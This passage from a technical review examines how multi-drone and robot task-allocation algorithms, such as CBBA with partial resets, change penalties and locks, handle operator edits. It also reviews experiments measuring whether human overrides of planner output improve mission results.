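| What the vehicles release | Tasks up for bidding again | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 30 |
| The two lowest bids in the fleet | 3, 4 | 30 |
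| The lowest bid of each vehicle | 2, 4 | 41 |
| Everything | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 41 |

Without a reset, vehicle A has no room for the new task, so the task goes undone. Releasing the fleet's two lowest bids doesn't help, because both belong to vehicle B. If each vehicle releases one task, A drops task 2 and takes the new one, which gives the same plan as a full reset.

The options also differ in speed. With no reset, the vehicles only have to agree on who takes the new task, which needs about $D$ rounds of bidding, where $D$ is the network diameter. A full reset can need $(N_t + 1)D$ rounds, where $N_t$ is the number of old tasks. In Buckman (2018), *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks*, a proof shows that a partial reset needs at most

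$$(n_r + 1)D$$

rounds if the $n_r$ released tasks are the last ones that the greedy procedure assigned. The vehicles in effect rewind the auction to a late stage, let the new task in, and finish it again. For 80 tasks and a network three hops across, releasing 24 tasks lowers the limit from 243 rounds to 75.

The fleet can also start from a deadline and work backwards. Buckman and colleagues set

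$$n_r = \frac{t_{\text{response}}}{d \cdot \Delta_{\text{comm}}}$$

where $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time available, $d$ is the diameter of the group of vehicles that takes part, and $\Delta_{\text{comm}}$ is the time one round takes. With six seconds, a diameter of three and a tenth of a second per round, the vehicles can release about 20 tasks. A smaller group usually has a smaller diameter, so each of its vehicles can release more.

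Buckman and colleagues tested these options in 100 simulations with 8 aircraft and 80 tasks at random locations. Each task was worth 1 point, and its value fell by 5 percent for every unit of time before an aircraft reached it. After the aircraft had agreed on a plan, eight new tasks arrived one after another. In one version of partial reset, each aircraft released its 3 lowest bids. In the other, the fleet released its 24 lowest bids, regardless of which aircraft held them.

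All the methods needed the same number of rounds until a new task arrived. After that, running without a reset was fastest and a full reset was slowest, both on average and in the worst case. Releasing the fleet's 24 lowest bids was faster than releasing 3 per aircraft. In some simulations, releasing 3 per aircraft took as long as a full reset. An aircraft with few tasks may have to release one that the greedy procedure assigned early, and this can reopen most of the auction.

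In one run that Buckman shows, full reset was so slow that new tasks arrived before the aircraft had dealt with earlier ones, and they went about three seconds without an agreed plan. With partial reset or no reset, they always agreed on a plan before the next task arrived.

Partial reset also produced better plans than no reset, and its scores were generally close to those of full reset. Results varied widely between simulations because full reset is itself greedy and sometimes does worse than a method that changes less. The aircraft in this comparison had spare room, which helps the no-reset method. Buckman and colleagues expect that method to fall further behind when vehicles are full, as A is in the table above.

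The study measured speed and score, but not how many tasks changed aircraft. For the fleet-wide version, the proof implies that at most 24 of the 80 old tasks could move each time a new one arrived, because tasks that the vehicles keep cannot be reassigned. That makes partial reset attractive for an operator who wants a quick repair and a mostly familiar plan, but the experiment included no operator edits.

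### Where partial reset conflicts with an operator

The proof requires the vehicles to release the tasks with the lowest bids, but an operator can change any task, including the most valuable one in the fleet.

Buckman and colleagues warn that if vehicles release tasks in any other order, they will not reach a plan without conflicts. This is a serious danger in their method because the vehicles release tasks in every round. An operator's edit happens only once, and ordinary bidding can still finish if the vehicle also releases every task it added after the one removed. But it may take much longer. Buckman shows that the time depends on the earliest task released, not on the number of tasks. If the operator removes the task that the greedy procedure assigned tenth out of 80, the vehicles may have to agree on about 70 tasks again, which could take up to 210 rounds in a network three hops across.

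A forced assignment can affect the auction as far back as its first bid. The vehicle now calculates all its bids with the forced task on its route, which may lower the bid that came first in the old auction. The old plan is then no longer the greedy solution to the new problem, as the proof for partial reset assumes. The safest course is a full reset right after the forced assignment, with the forced task kept out of the auction. Later changes can use partial resets again.

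Partial reset can also undo the operator's order. In the four-task case, if the software records the true scores, A's bids after the order are 10 on task 1 and 4 on task 3. Each vehicle then releases the task on which it bid lowest, so A gives up task 3, the task the operator wanted it to have, and B gives up task 2. A then bids 9 on task 2 and B bids 6 on task 3, which restores the old plan. This will happen often, since operators tend to force assignments that the planner scores low. They probably wouldn't need to force an assignment that it scored high.

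A lasting forced bid of 100 would prevent this, because A would then release task 3 last. Reserving the task also works, and it doesn't distort the reported score.

### Making changes more expensive

Against needless reshuffling, the planner can charge a penalty $\mu$ for every task that changes vehicles and look for the plan that maximizes

$$S(P) - \mu\, d(P, P_0)$$

where $S(P)$ is the ordinary score. In the example with V, W and X, the reshuffle gained 2 points by moving two tasks. With a penalty of 1.5 per task it would cost 3, so the planner would leave tasks 5 and 7 alone.

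The penalty also limits how much score the fleet can lose. If the best plan without a penalty would move $m$ tasks, the chosen plan scores at most $\mu m$ less, because otherwise the first plan would still score higher after subtracting the penalty. This bound assumes that the planner finds the exact optimum, so a greedy planner may lose more.

CBBA vehicles can get a similar effect by adding a bonus to the tasks they already hold. Bertuccelli and colleagues use

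$$\tilde c_{ij} = c_{ij} + \Delta_{ij}\, x_{ij}^0$$

where $x_{ij}^0$ is 1 if vehicle $i$ had task $j$ in the previous plan and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the size of the bonus. A rival now has to beat the current holder by more than the bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, the two drones whose scores vary between 5.9 and 6.1 would stop trading their target. The bonus for a task is the same whatever else the vehicle holds, so if gains diminished before, they still do, and the convergence proof survives.

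Bertuccelli and colleagues tried this with two aircraft and three targets whose values the sensors measured with random errors. Without the bonus, one aircraft kept switching among all three targets and then settled on target 2, although target 1 was the right choice. With the bonus, it settled on target 1. In another run, the assignments stopped changing by the fourth time step and matched the best plan. These two examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

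A bonus is a poor way to protect an operator's order. In the four-task case, A scores 9 on task 2 and only 4 on task 3, so it would need a bonus above 5 to keep task 3. A bonus that large on every task would also block many useful changes.

### Locking part of the plan

A lock is more reliable for assignments that must not change. Deng and colleagues apply one to every task that has started by the time of the replan, $T^R$:

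$$x_{ir} = x_{ir}^0, \quad s_i = s_i^0, \quad e_i = e_i^0 \qquad \text{whenever } s_i^0 \le T^R$$

Replacing $T^R$ with $T^R + h$ extends the lock to tasks that start within the next $h$ minutes, so a drone two minutes from the clinic doesn't turn around for a slightly better plan. The same kind of rule can lock an operator's order in place, however far ahead the task is.

For tasks that have not started, Deng and colleagues add penalties for $\Delta x$ and $\Delta t$ to the planner's costs. They give the project's finishing time a much larger weight, so the penalties mainly affect the choice between plans that finish at about the same time. In their example, a delivery of materials for an air duct is late, so the planner has the transport robot move the duct before the materials, reversing the original order.

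The locks and penalties did not slow the planner down. In tests with 14 to 27 tasks, it took 0.02 seconds on average to replan around new time limits, compared with 0.05 seconds to plan from scratch with such limits. Deng and colleagues did not measure how much the penalties delayed project completion.

A locked task may become impossible. Either the software then has to report the conflict, as HECTOR does, or the lock needs a condition that ends it.

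### Thresholds and smoothing

The planner can also look for better plans all the time but offer one only if the improvement is large enough:

$$S(P_{\text{new}}) \ge (1 + \theta)\, S(P_{\text{old}})$$

OPS-USERS used a threshold of 10 percent. As long as no new plan's improvement passes that threshold, the old plan scores at most about 9 percent less than the best one the planner has found, provided that the planner rescores the old plan with current information. Small improvements can add up until together they pass the threshold, so the operator sees fewer but possibly larger changes.

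This doesn't protect an order either. Going from 22 points back to 30 is a 36 percent gain, so the planner would recommend undoing the operator's edit as a clear improvement.

If the trouble comes from noisy measurements, the software can smooth them before the vehicles bid. A common method is

$$\hat c_t = \alpha c_t + (1 - \alpha)\hat c_{t-1}$$

where $c_t$ is the latest measurement and $\hat c_t$ is the value the planner uses. With $\alpha = 0.2$, independent random errors shrink to about a third of their original size. The drawback is delay: after a sudden real change, the planner needs 11 updates to register 90 percent of it. The software should therefore smooth sensor readings but not values that the operator enters. When headquarters doubles the priority of a target, the vehicles should not take 11 updates to find out.

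### What stability costs

Chen and Deng simulated robots installing the 27 parts of a timber wall while a person sometimes added or removed a part without warning. Their planner kept each robot's assignment as long as the robot could still carry it out, and reassigned only the rest. They compared it over 100 runs with two planners that planned each step from scratch, one greedy and one that optimized the current step.

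With two robots and random interventions, the stable planner took 17.87 cycles to finish the wall, compared with 17.82 for the greedy planner and 18.57 for the optimizer. The stable planner never moved a part from one robot to another, but the other two did so only about once every 8 and 12 replans, so there were few reassignments to prevent. With three robots, the greedy planner made 0.73 changes per replan and still took slightly longer than the stable one.

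The stable planner divided the work less evenly, however. With three robots, the standard deviation of the number of parts per robot was 2.70 under the stable planner and 1.00 under the optimizer. The gap was even wider when nobody intervened (3.51 versus 0.58), so the imbalance probably comes from how the planner assigns new parts rather than from how it limits changes to existing assignments.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) studies the trade-off more directly, although it counts changes to the world instead of changes to an earlier plan. In one example, a truck can deliver two packages by two equally short routes, but only one returns it to its depot. A planner that considers only route length may choose either.

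In a satellite-scheduling problem, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed 8 facts about the starting situation. The least disruptive plan changed only 3 facts but had a cost of 12. Some other plans changed fewer than 8 facts and still had a cost of 9.

On most problems, the best-scoring plan already disrupted the schedule as little as the alternatives did. With the exact method, considering disruption only to break ties reduced it in 10 percent of the problems, and putting it ahead of score reduced it in 37 percent. That method solved at most 138 of 1,847 problems, so the percentages may not hold for large ones. Still, there is little reason for a planner not to break ties in favor of the old plan, since doing so doesn't worsen the score.

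### The case for starting over

Keeping the schedule stable is only worthwhile if the old plan was reasonable, because a planner that penalizes changes also penalizes corrections to that plan's errors. Bertuccelli and colleagues acknowledge that replanning immediately is the right response when the information is exact.

Old assignments can distort the bids on a new task, even for a vehicle that has room for it. Buckman analyzes this for tasks that lose value over time. If a vehicle inserts a new task before others on its path, its bid is

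$$\text{value of the new task} - (1 - \lambda^{\delta}) \times \text{value of the later tasks}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of value that a task keeps per unit of time and $\delta$ is the delay that the new task causes.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.95 and a drone has tasks worth 8 points scheduled when an urgent one arrives. Doing the urgent task immediately would earn 2 points but delay the others by 5 units of time, reducing their value by 1.81, for a net gain of 0.19. Doing it last, 30 units later, would earn 0.43 and delay nothing. The drone therefore puts the urgent task last, which is the better choice by the planner's measure as long as the drone must keep all its other tasks. A full reset could give some of those tasks to other drones and let this one go straight to the emergency.

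Chen and Deng's rule has a related weakness. It checks whether a robot can still do its task, but not whether another robot could now do it much better. If an operator reports that a drone's camera has become blurry but is still usable, such a rule would leave the drone's assignments unchanged. When an operator corrects a fact, the software should remove the bonus or penalty from every assignment that relied on the old information.

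A correction that concerns only one vehicle doesn't require the whole fleet to start over. In Johnson and colleagues' method, that vehicle drops its bundle of tasks and rebuilds it, while the others keep their tasks unless it outbids them. For wider corrections, the ground station can calculate a full reset in the background, with the operator's orders still in force, and show how many points the reset would gain and which tasks would move.

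## What experiments show when people change the plan

Even if a planner carries out every edit correctly, the mission will suffer if people choose bad edits. Most experiments on how well people choose put volunteers in charge of a simulated mission and compare the results with those of the algorithm alone, or of people who plan by hand.

### Guiding CBBA in a search mission

The OPS-USERS experiment tested people working with CBBA itself. Cummings and colleagues gave each participant two search drones, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat, which had to find moving targets, keep track of them and destroy the hostile ones. After about 30 minutes of training, each person ran three ten-minute missions. The software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with a different interval in each mission.

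Participants could accept a proposed plan, try out changes to it or add search tasks. The participants in Cummings and colleagues' analysis changed about 30 percent of the proposed plans.

For comparison, one person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This person opened every plan when prompted, accepted it unchanged and never added a search task.

| Measure | Participants compared with the obedient operator |
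|---|---|
| Area covered | up to 30% more, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every interval |
| Tracking time | no detectable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | no significant difference |

The gap in area searched closed at the 120-second replanning interval because the obedient operator's coverage improved as the interval grew. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because the vehicles search when they have no other task. New tracking and strike tasks reach them only at the next replan, so a longer interval leaves more time for searching. Part of the participants' advantage at shorter intervals may therefore have come from the planner replanning too often.

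At 120 seconds, participants still found over 20 percent more targets than the obedient operator, although they covered about as much ground. They probably searched in better places or at better times. Since the targets kept moving, returning to an area that the vehicles had already searched could help.

People could do little to improve tracking. The planner kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time, and a person could help only indirectly, by sending vehicles to look for lost targets. Strikes followed fixed rules, with the armed drone shadowing a hostile target until the operator gave permission to fire. An operator who followed the plan could give that permission just as well as one who changed it.

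The obedient operator neither changed plans nor added search tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two actions. Search tasks may account for much of the gain, since the planner planned only four waypoints ahead. If so, a planner with a longer horizon might have found some of the extra targets without the operator's help.

### Nine participants out of 31

The experiment had 31 participants, but the comparison includes only nine. Participants were instructed to review the planner's proposals at every prompt, and a statistical analysis of their behavior showed that only these nine did. Cummings and colleagues excluded the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes, because the nine performed significantly better.

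The gain of up to 50 percent therefore comes from a group that the researchers selected afterwards for behavior associated with good results. If the other 22 operators had found exactly as many targets as the obedient operator, the average gain across all 31 would have been at most about 15 percent, but they may have found more or fewer. Cummings and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which operators who refused to work with the planner could lower the system's performance and increase their own workload.

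The nine were also not typical of the people who might use such a system. They played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants with military experience tended to dislike uncrewed vehicles. The nine were busy for only 44 percent of the mission on average, and earlier research suggests that performance can drop significantly above 70 percent.

Using a single person as the baseline matters less, because the role required almost no judgment. This obedient operator usually responded to a prompt in under half a second. They also ran 27 missions, which gave them far more practice than the participants had. If the extra practice made any difference, it should have helped the baseline.

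The experiment is good evidence that a cooperative operator with time to think can improve on a short-sighted search planner. It does not show how much improvement to expect from an average operator.

### Planning by hand when drones fail

OPS-USERS had no condition in which people planned without an algorithm. Ramchurn and colleagues compared planning with and without the max-sum algorithm in a study of 40 people. The participants worked in pairs. One person assigned tasks to six simulated drones while the other watched the drones' cameras and labeled targets. Each map hid 20 targets, and the pair received hints such as a report of many casualties northeast of the base.

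Each pair completed four runs of up to ten minutes. They assigned every drone by hand in two runs, and in the other two max-sum proposed assignments, which the pair could change. With each method, all six drones worked normally in one run, and three failed at unexpected moments in the other.

| Average per run | By hand, no failures | Max-sum, no failures | By hand, failures | Max-sum, failures |
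|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments people made themselves | 27.4 | 5.7 | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Workload reported by the person planning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 29.9 |

Max-sum saved effort but did not help people find significantly more targets, with or without failures. One likely reason is that people decided where to search under both methods. Max-sum only divided the search tasks among the drones, which a person can do reasonably well with six drones.

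The clearest benefit was that pairs with max-sum needed 32 fewer mouse clicks on average when drones failed. They also completed more tasks, an average of 5.9 compared with 2.6, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The standard deviation with max-sum was 8.1, larger than the average, so a few pairs with very high counts probably pulled the average up. The difference across all tasks just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). It was significant only for tasks that sent a drone to a single point, not for tasks that covered a region.

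Participants reported a higher workload with max-sum than when planning by hand if all the drones kept flying, but a slightly lower one if some failed. When no drones fail, checking the algorithm's proposals can apparently be more tiring than making a plan yourself. One participant described watching each new allocation "from the corner of my eye, just to make sure".

Pairs using the max-sum algorithm kept most of its assignments and changed about five per run. They also found ways to work around it. The software had no command for emergency plans, so some pairs sent two drones to an important area, where max-sum would pass one drone's task to the other if the first failed. Others used tasks as waypoints to make a drone fly their preferred route.

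In interviews, participants said that max-sum didn't account for which tasks they wanted to put first and sent drones over areas they had already explored. Both problems are gaps in its score function. One participant wanted to tell it in advance what to do if a particular drone failed. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest giving people more control over the kind of plan the algorithm proposes, since correcting a finished plan adds work.

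These results don't show whether the five changes per run improved the plans, because the pairs never had to accept max-sum's proposals unchanged. The study shows what an algorithm adds to human planning, while OPS-USERS is better evidence on the effect of human input.

The effect of the failures is also uncertain. Pairs found significantly fewer targets when drones failed, but with each method, the run with failures always came second. Ramchurn and colleagues found that performance declined over the session, probably because people got tired, so fatigue may explain some of the drop. The comparison between max-sum and planning by hand is more reliable because half the pairs started with each.

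### Telling an algorithm where to look

People can also help by directing the computer's search for a better plan, without changing the plan themselves. A series of experiments called Human-Guided Search tested this on routing and layout problems in which people had no information that the computer lacked, so any improvement had to come from better use of computing time.

In the vehicle-routing version, trucks with limited capacity had to reach customers during set hours. A person marked each customer as high, medium or low mobility. The computer then considered only moves that reassigned high-mobility customers to routes without any low-mobility customers. Marking customers as low therefore worked like a temporary lock and let the computer search the rest of the schedule more deeply.

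*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) reports results on a standard set of routing problems. After 90 minutes of computing and 90 minutes of human guidance, the plans needed 11.88 trucks on average. When the same software ran alone for 20 hours, its plans needed 12.06. Guidance thus saved about one truck for every five or six problems, in much less time. The best solutions known from any method needed 11.5.

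Klau and colleagues also trained four students for two to four hours and gave them ten minutes to guide a search on each problem. They compared the results with an unguided search that ran for up to 150 minutes. In one problem, a driver had to deliver as many packages as possible within a distance limit. In the other, people rearranged the points of a network diagram so that fewer lines crossed. Each problem had 20 trials:

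| Length of unguided search | Deliveries: guided better / worse | Diagrams: guided better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

On the delivery problem, the unguided search needed an average of 61 minutes to match ten minutes of guided search. The time varied widely, though, and in half the trials the unguided search was ahead after 20 minutes. On the diagram problem, the advantage of guidance lasted longer, but guided search lost by larger margins than it won by.

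Computers are much faster now. The 150-minute search beat the students in 16 of the 20 delivery trials, and a machine 15 times as fast would finish it in ten minutes. But the students would also be guiding a faster search, so the old results do not show who would win today.

The kind of problem also matters. Klau and colleagues asked people to improve rectangle packings that a computer had worked on for two hours. People could see which parts were already tightly packed and direct the computer's search to the rest. On average, they got one percentage point closer to the optimum in about 15 minutes, though knowing the score they had to reach may have helped. In a simplified protein-folding problem, people found it hard to guide the search, perhaps because the geometry was less intuitive.

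### Which part of the work people do well

In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) separated three skills that guided search requires. Three people with at least eight hours of experience tried each skill on delivery schedules for 100 customers.

Participants were good at deciding when to stop a search. Each search could run for two minutes. They stopped it after just under one minute on average, by which time it had found 74 to 81 percent of the improvement available in the full two minutes. A rule that always stopped after 60 seconds would have obtained 68 percent, and a fixed rule needed 90 seconds to reach 80 percent.

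They were also fairly good at focusing a short search. All three beat the unfocused search during the first 30 to 40 seconds, but only one was still ahead after two minutes. This is probably because a narrow search eventually runs out of good moves, while a broad one keeps finding them. Scott and colleagues suggest widening the search as time passes.

The three participants had much more trouble picking out the customers whose reassignment would improve the schedule. Random guesses would have been right 10.9 percent of the time. Two participants were right 16 and 19 percent of the time, and the third only 9 percent. They missed most of the customers worth reassigning and found the task frustrating, with one saying "that's what the computer is good at".

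Three people are too few to show how common these abilities are, but when two beginners later focused the search, they improved 68 percent of the schedules, compared with 56 percent for unfocused searches. The two often succeeded on different schedules, so when two operators disagree about where to search, it may be worth trying both suggestions.

These results suggest that an operator with a fleet in the air would do better to give a command such as "look for a better plan on the east side" than to work out the exact swap by hand. The experiments did not test whether people can still do this while watching cameras and answering messages.

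### When people want a different plan

People in these search experiments were supposed to want whatever the score measured. A study by Forest and colleagues at Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, shows what can happen when people want something else. According to Clare and colleagues, six people in the study planned missions for several drones before takeoff, with help from an algorithm.

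The score function had five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. Some versions of the software let participants change the weights on these factors. The instructions encouraged everyone to maximize target value and minimize mission time.

A version in which participants could not change the weights produced the best plans by those two measures. In discussions afterwards, participants said that they had set their own limits on risk and had considered more than time and value, so the results do not necessarily mean that control over the weights made people plan worse.

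Suppose one plan destroys targets worth 100 points in 60 minutes, with a 20 percent chance of losing a drone. Another destroys targets worth 90 points in 65 minutes, with a 5 percent chance of losing one. The first plan is better on both stated measures, points and time. A person who chooses the second gives up 10 points to lower the chance of a loss by 15 percentage points. If we ignore the extra five minutes, that is a good trade when a drone is worth more than about 67 points.

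The participants may have made such trades deliberately, or they may have used the weights badly and mentioned risk afterwards to explain a poor plan. They may also have misunderstood the task, assuming that risk should count because the software displayed it and let them set a weight for it. With six people, the result could also be due to chance. If the researchers had asked each person for a risk limit in advance, they could have checked whether the plans stayed within it. They could also have simulated each plan many times and counted the drones lost.

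Participants gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control and trusted its plans more, but this isn't evidence that the plans were better. In Clare's later experiment with adjustable weights, participants rated themselves higher, but mission performance did not improve significantly. Thomer (2007), in *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*, found that software designed around appropriate trust significantly affected users' trust but affected the quality of the final plans only in some cases.

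Some people may also choose a lower-scoring plan because it is easier to understand. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), which studies solutions to packing problems, discusses how to identify when people prefer simpler solutions that are objectively worse. It recommends testing how well people can use a solution, as well as asking which they like. For a drone fleet, a simple plan might be easier to repair after a failure, but a score calculated before takeoff would not include that benefit.

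### Finding errors in the planner's data

A planner can also follow its score function exactly and still produce a bad plan because someone gave it wrong data. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people catch such errors. Each of 22 participants judged six plans for a team of search-and-rescue robots. The errors were in the problem description, which can contain mistakes such as a wrong robot speed.

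A participant who doubted a plan could ask why a particular robot was not doing a particular task. The software then built an alternative plan in which the robot did that task, with a new schedule and new routes, and reported whether it was feasible. If it was, the software listed the changes in assignments and any differences in timing above 10 percent, along with possible causes such as a robot's speed. A person who knows that a robot is fast might see from the answer that the planner's settings list it as slow.

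These explanations significantly improved people's ability to find and correct errors, which improved the team's performance. The question works much like a what-if edit in OPS-USERS, but it leads people to the faulty number.

Other recent studies cover only part of the problem. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025), 28 employees of the company Terranova tried to correct faulty work schedules with and without an explanation tool. An answer counted as correct only if it passed all of the tool's checks, so an employee with a good reason for breaking a rule would have received no credit.

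*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) studies the reverse case, in which software advises the person supervising a team of drones, and measures targets found and area covered. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one written sentence into a mission for up to five drones. It had no human participants and presents its implications for operators as hypotheses. The evidence on people who edit an algorithm's plan during a drone mission therefore still comes mainly from OPS-USERS and the max-sum study.

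### Scoring people by the planner's own formula

Many of these experiments score people with the same formula that the algorithm tries to maximize. This makes the grading objective, but it gives no credit for what an operator knows that the formula leaves out, which is the main reason for having an operator. If the planner has already found the highest-scoring plan, the operator's edits can only match or lower that score.

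If the planner is not exact, an edit can raise a plan's score, but at most to the best possible score. Human-Guided Search measured such gains. They show that people can help an algorithm search, but they are not evidence that people can correct a score function that leaves something out.

Let $S$ be the planner's score for a plan and $U$ its real value. The real effect of an edit is

$$\Delta U = \Delta S + \Delta(U - S)$$

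where $\Delta$ means the change from the old plan to the new one. An experiment that reports only $\Delta S$ leaves out the second term, which contains everything the operator knows and the planner doesn't.

In the four-task case with smoke, a planner without data on the smoke gives its own plan a score of 30, but the plan's true value is 24. If the operator switches to the best plan, whose score and true value are both 26, the score falls by 4 points but the true value rises by 2. An experiment that judged the edit by the planner's score would count it as a mistake.

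OPS-USERS and the max-sum study avoided part of this problem by measuring results in the simulated mission, such as how many targets people found. Those results can reveal a weakness in the planner's formula. But a simulation also contains only what its designers put in. If they left out aftershocks, an operator who kept a heavy robot away from a damaged building would seem only to waste time.

*Guided Exploration of Iterative Schedule Modifications* (2026) applies the same idea to railway scheduling. After each manual change, the software simulates the effect on operations. This gives the person a way to judge the change without relying on the optimizer's score, although it is only as good as the simulation.

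Researchers can also plant an error or leave out a fact, as in the study by Schneider and colleagues, so that they know which edits are right. But they then also decide how often the planner is wrong, which can determine whether human editing seems worthwhile.

Suppose operators correct 80 percent of faulty plans and spoil 10 percent of sound ones. If half of 100 plans are faulty, they make 40 good edits and 5 bad ones. If only two are faulty, they make fewer than two good edits and about ten bad ones. When errors are rare, people might also become less alert, or edit less because they trust the planner more. An experiment with many planted errors would not show either effect.

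Planting the fact also removes much of the operator's work. In a real mission, someone has to notice the smoke, realize it matters to the plan and work out which assignments it affects. A participant who knows the experiment is about faulty plans already knows to look for problems.

A more informative experiment would include many missions in which the planner is right. In missions where the planner is missing a fact, the researchers would give that fact to some operators but not others, and in a third condition they would give it directly to the planner. Independent mission results would then show how much the fact can improve the outcome and how much of that improvement operators can achieve by editing the plan.

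## Deciding whether an override is worth its cost

An operator who suspects smoke over task 3 often has to decide whether to override the plan before anyone can confirm it. Ordering A to do the task loses points if the air is clear, while leaving the plan alone wastes B's trip and loses the 6 points expected from it if B can't see anything there. The right choice depends on the size of each loss and how likely the smoke is.

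### The rule and its thresholds

Let $p$ be the probability that the unmodeled factor is real, and $L$ the loss it would cause if the plan stayed as it is. Let $C$ be the cost of the override by the planner's own score, and $D$ the cost of disrupting the rest of the schedule. Keeping the plan loses $pL$ on average, while the override costs $C + D$ either way. The override is therefore worth making when

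$$pL > C + D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C + D}{L}$$

In the four-task case, the plans have these true values:

| Plan | No smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 30 | 24 |
| A does task 3, best repair | 26 | 26 |
| A does task 3, greedy repair | 22 | 22 |

With the best repair, $L$ is 6 and $C$ is 4, so the override is worthwhile if the probability of smoke is above 2/3. With greedy repair, $C$ is 8, so the override isn't worthwhile even if the operator is right about the smoke. The operator should then look for a better repair, or enter the smoke as a fact instead of overriding the plan.

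Disruption raises the probability of smoke needed to justify an override. The best repair moves two tasks to different vehicles. Deducting half a point for each move makes $D$ equal to 1, so smoke has to be more than 5/6 likely. Software can count the moves, but someone has to decide how many points to deduct for each. It may be easier to start with how sure the operator is and work out how much disruption is acceptable. An operator who is 75 percent sure of the smoke expects to gain half a point before disruption is deducted, so the override is worthwhile only if the deduction is less than half a point.

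$L$ should include only losses that the override avoids. If the smoke would also lower A's score on task 3 from 4 to 2, the repaired plan is worth 24 with smoke, the same as the original, so the override gains nothing even if the smoke is certain.

The operator may also be able to check for smoke first, for instance through another drone's camera. If the check is reliable, they override only when there is smoke, and the plan is worth 26 points with smoke and 30 without. If smoke is 56 percent likely, keeping the plan is worth about 26.6 points on average and checking first is worth about 27.8, so the check is worthwhile if making it loses less than about 1.1 points. Checks are most valuable near the threshold, where this one would be worth 1.33 points. They are less valuable when the operator is already almost certain, because the result would rarely change their mind.

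### How reliable is the operator?

The operator's report of smoke is evidence, and its strength depends on how often the operator is right. Let $\pi$ be the *prior*, the probability of smoke before the report. The *hit rate* $h$ is the share of smoky cases in which the operator reports smoke, and the *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the share of clear cases in which they report it anyway. Bayes' rule gives the probability of smoke after a report:

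$$p = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose the prior probability of smoke is 0.3, the hit rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1. Of 100 missions, 30 have smoke, and the operator reports it in 27 of those. The operator also reports smoke in 7 of the 70 clear missions. So 27 of 34 reports are right, and $p$ is 0.79. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3, there are 21 false reports, so 27 of 48 reports are right and $p$ falls to 0.56.

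With the best repair and no disruption cost, the fleet should act on the first operator's report but not the second's. With a disruption cost of 1, it should act on neither.

The prior matters as much as the operator's skill. With a hit rate of 0.9, the probability of smoke after a report is:

| Prior | False-alarm rate 0.1 | False-alarm rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
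| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

If smoke is rare, even a good operator's report of it is more likely wrong than right. Noticing every case of smoke helps only a little. With a prior of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, raising the hit rate from 0.9 to 1 raises $p$, the probability that a report of smoke is correct, from 0.56 to 0.59.

These rates have to come from a record of past reports. *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* describes a related method for stock orders, called FIND, which uses past forecasts to convert a single estimate of demand into a probability distribution. An operator's record could similarly be used to convert "I think that's smoke" into a probability, but a reliable estimate requires many reports. If an operator has been right in 8 of 10 reports, the 95 percent confidence interval for their long-run accuracy runs from about 44 to 97 percent, so ten reports are too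 few to tell whether they meet a threshold of 67 percent.

Pooling everyone's reports gives more data but hides differences between people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study in which some judges made better decisions than the algorithm that advised them. A rule based on the average judge would not have accounted for those judges.

Operators' stated confidence is no substitute for a record. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people checking facts with AI predictions gave too little weight to confident predictions, mostly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and, to a lesser extent, because they distrusted the AI.

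A second opinion helps only if it is independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who combines private information with an AI recommendation in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They consider errors such as *correlation neglect*, treating overlapping evidence as if it were separate. Suppose two operators with false-alarm rates of 0.3 both report smoke. If they judged independently, the second report raises $p$ from 0.56 to 0.79, enough to justify the override. If the same hazy video misled both, the second report may add nothing.

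### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the ideal case for an override in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. The injury is easy to verify, it is missing from the formula's data, and its effect on the trip is obvious. In the terms above, $p$ is close to 1 and $L$ is much larger than the cost of the override. Meehl favored formulas in most other cases, because people who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

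Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the value of overrides in a field experiment at an American car parts retailer. An algorithm flagged slow-selling products for removal, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. The researchers had some stores follow the buyers' overrides and a random selection of other stores ignore them. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

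Stores that followed the overrides made 5.77 percent less profit, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overrides raised profit by more than 23 percent for products new to the market, but the loss came from mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

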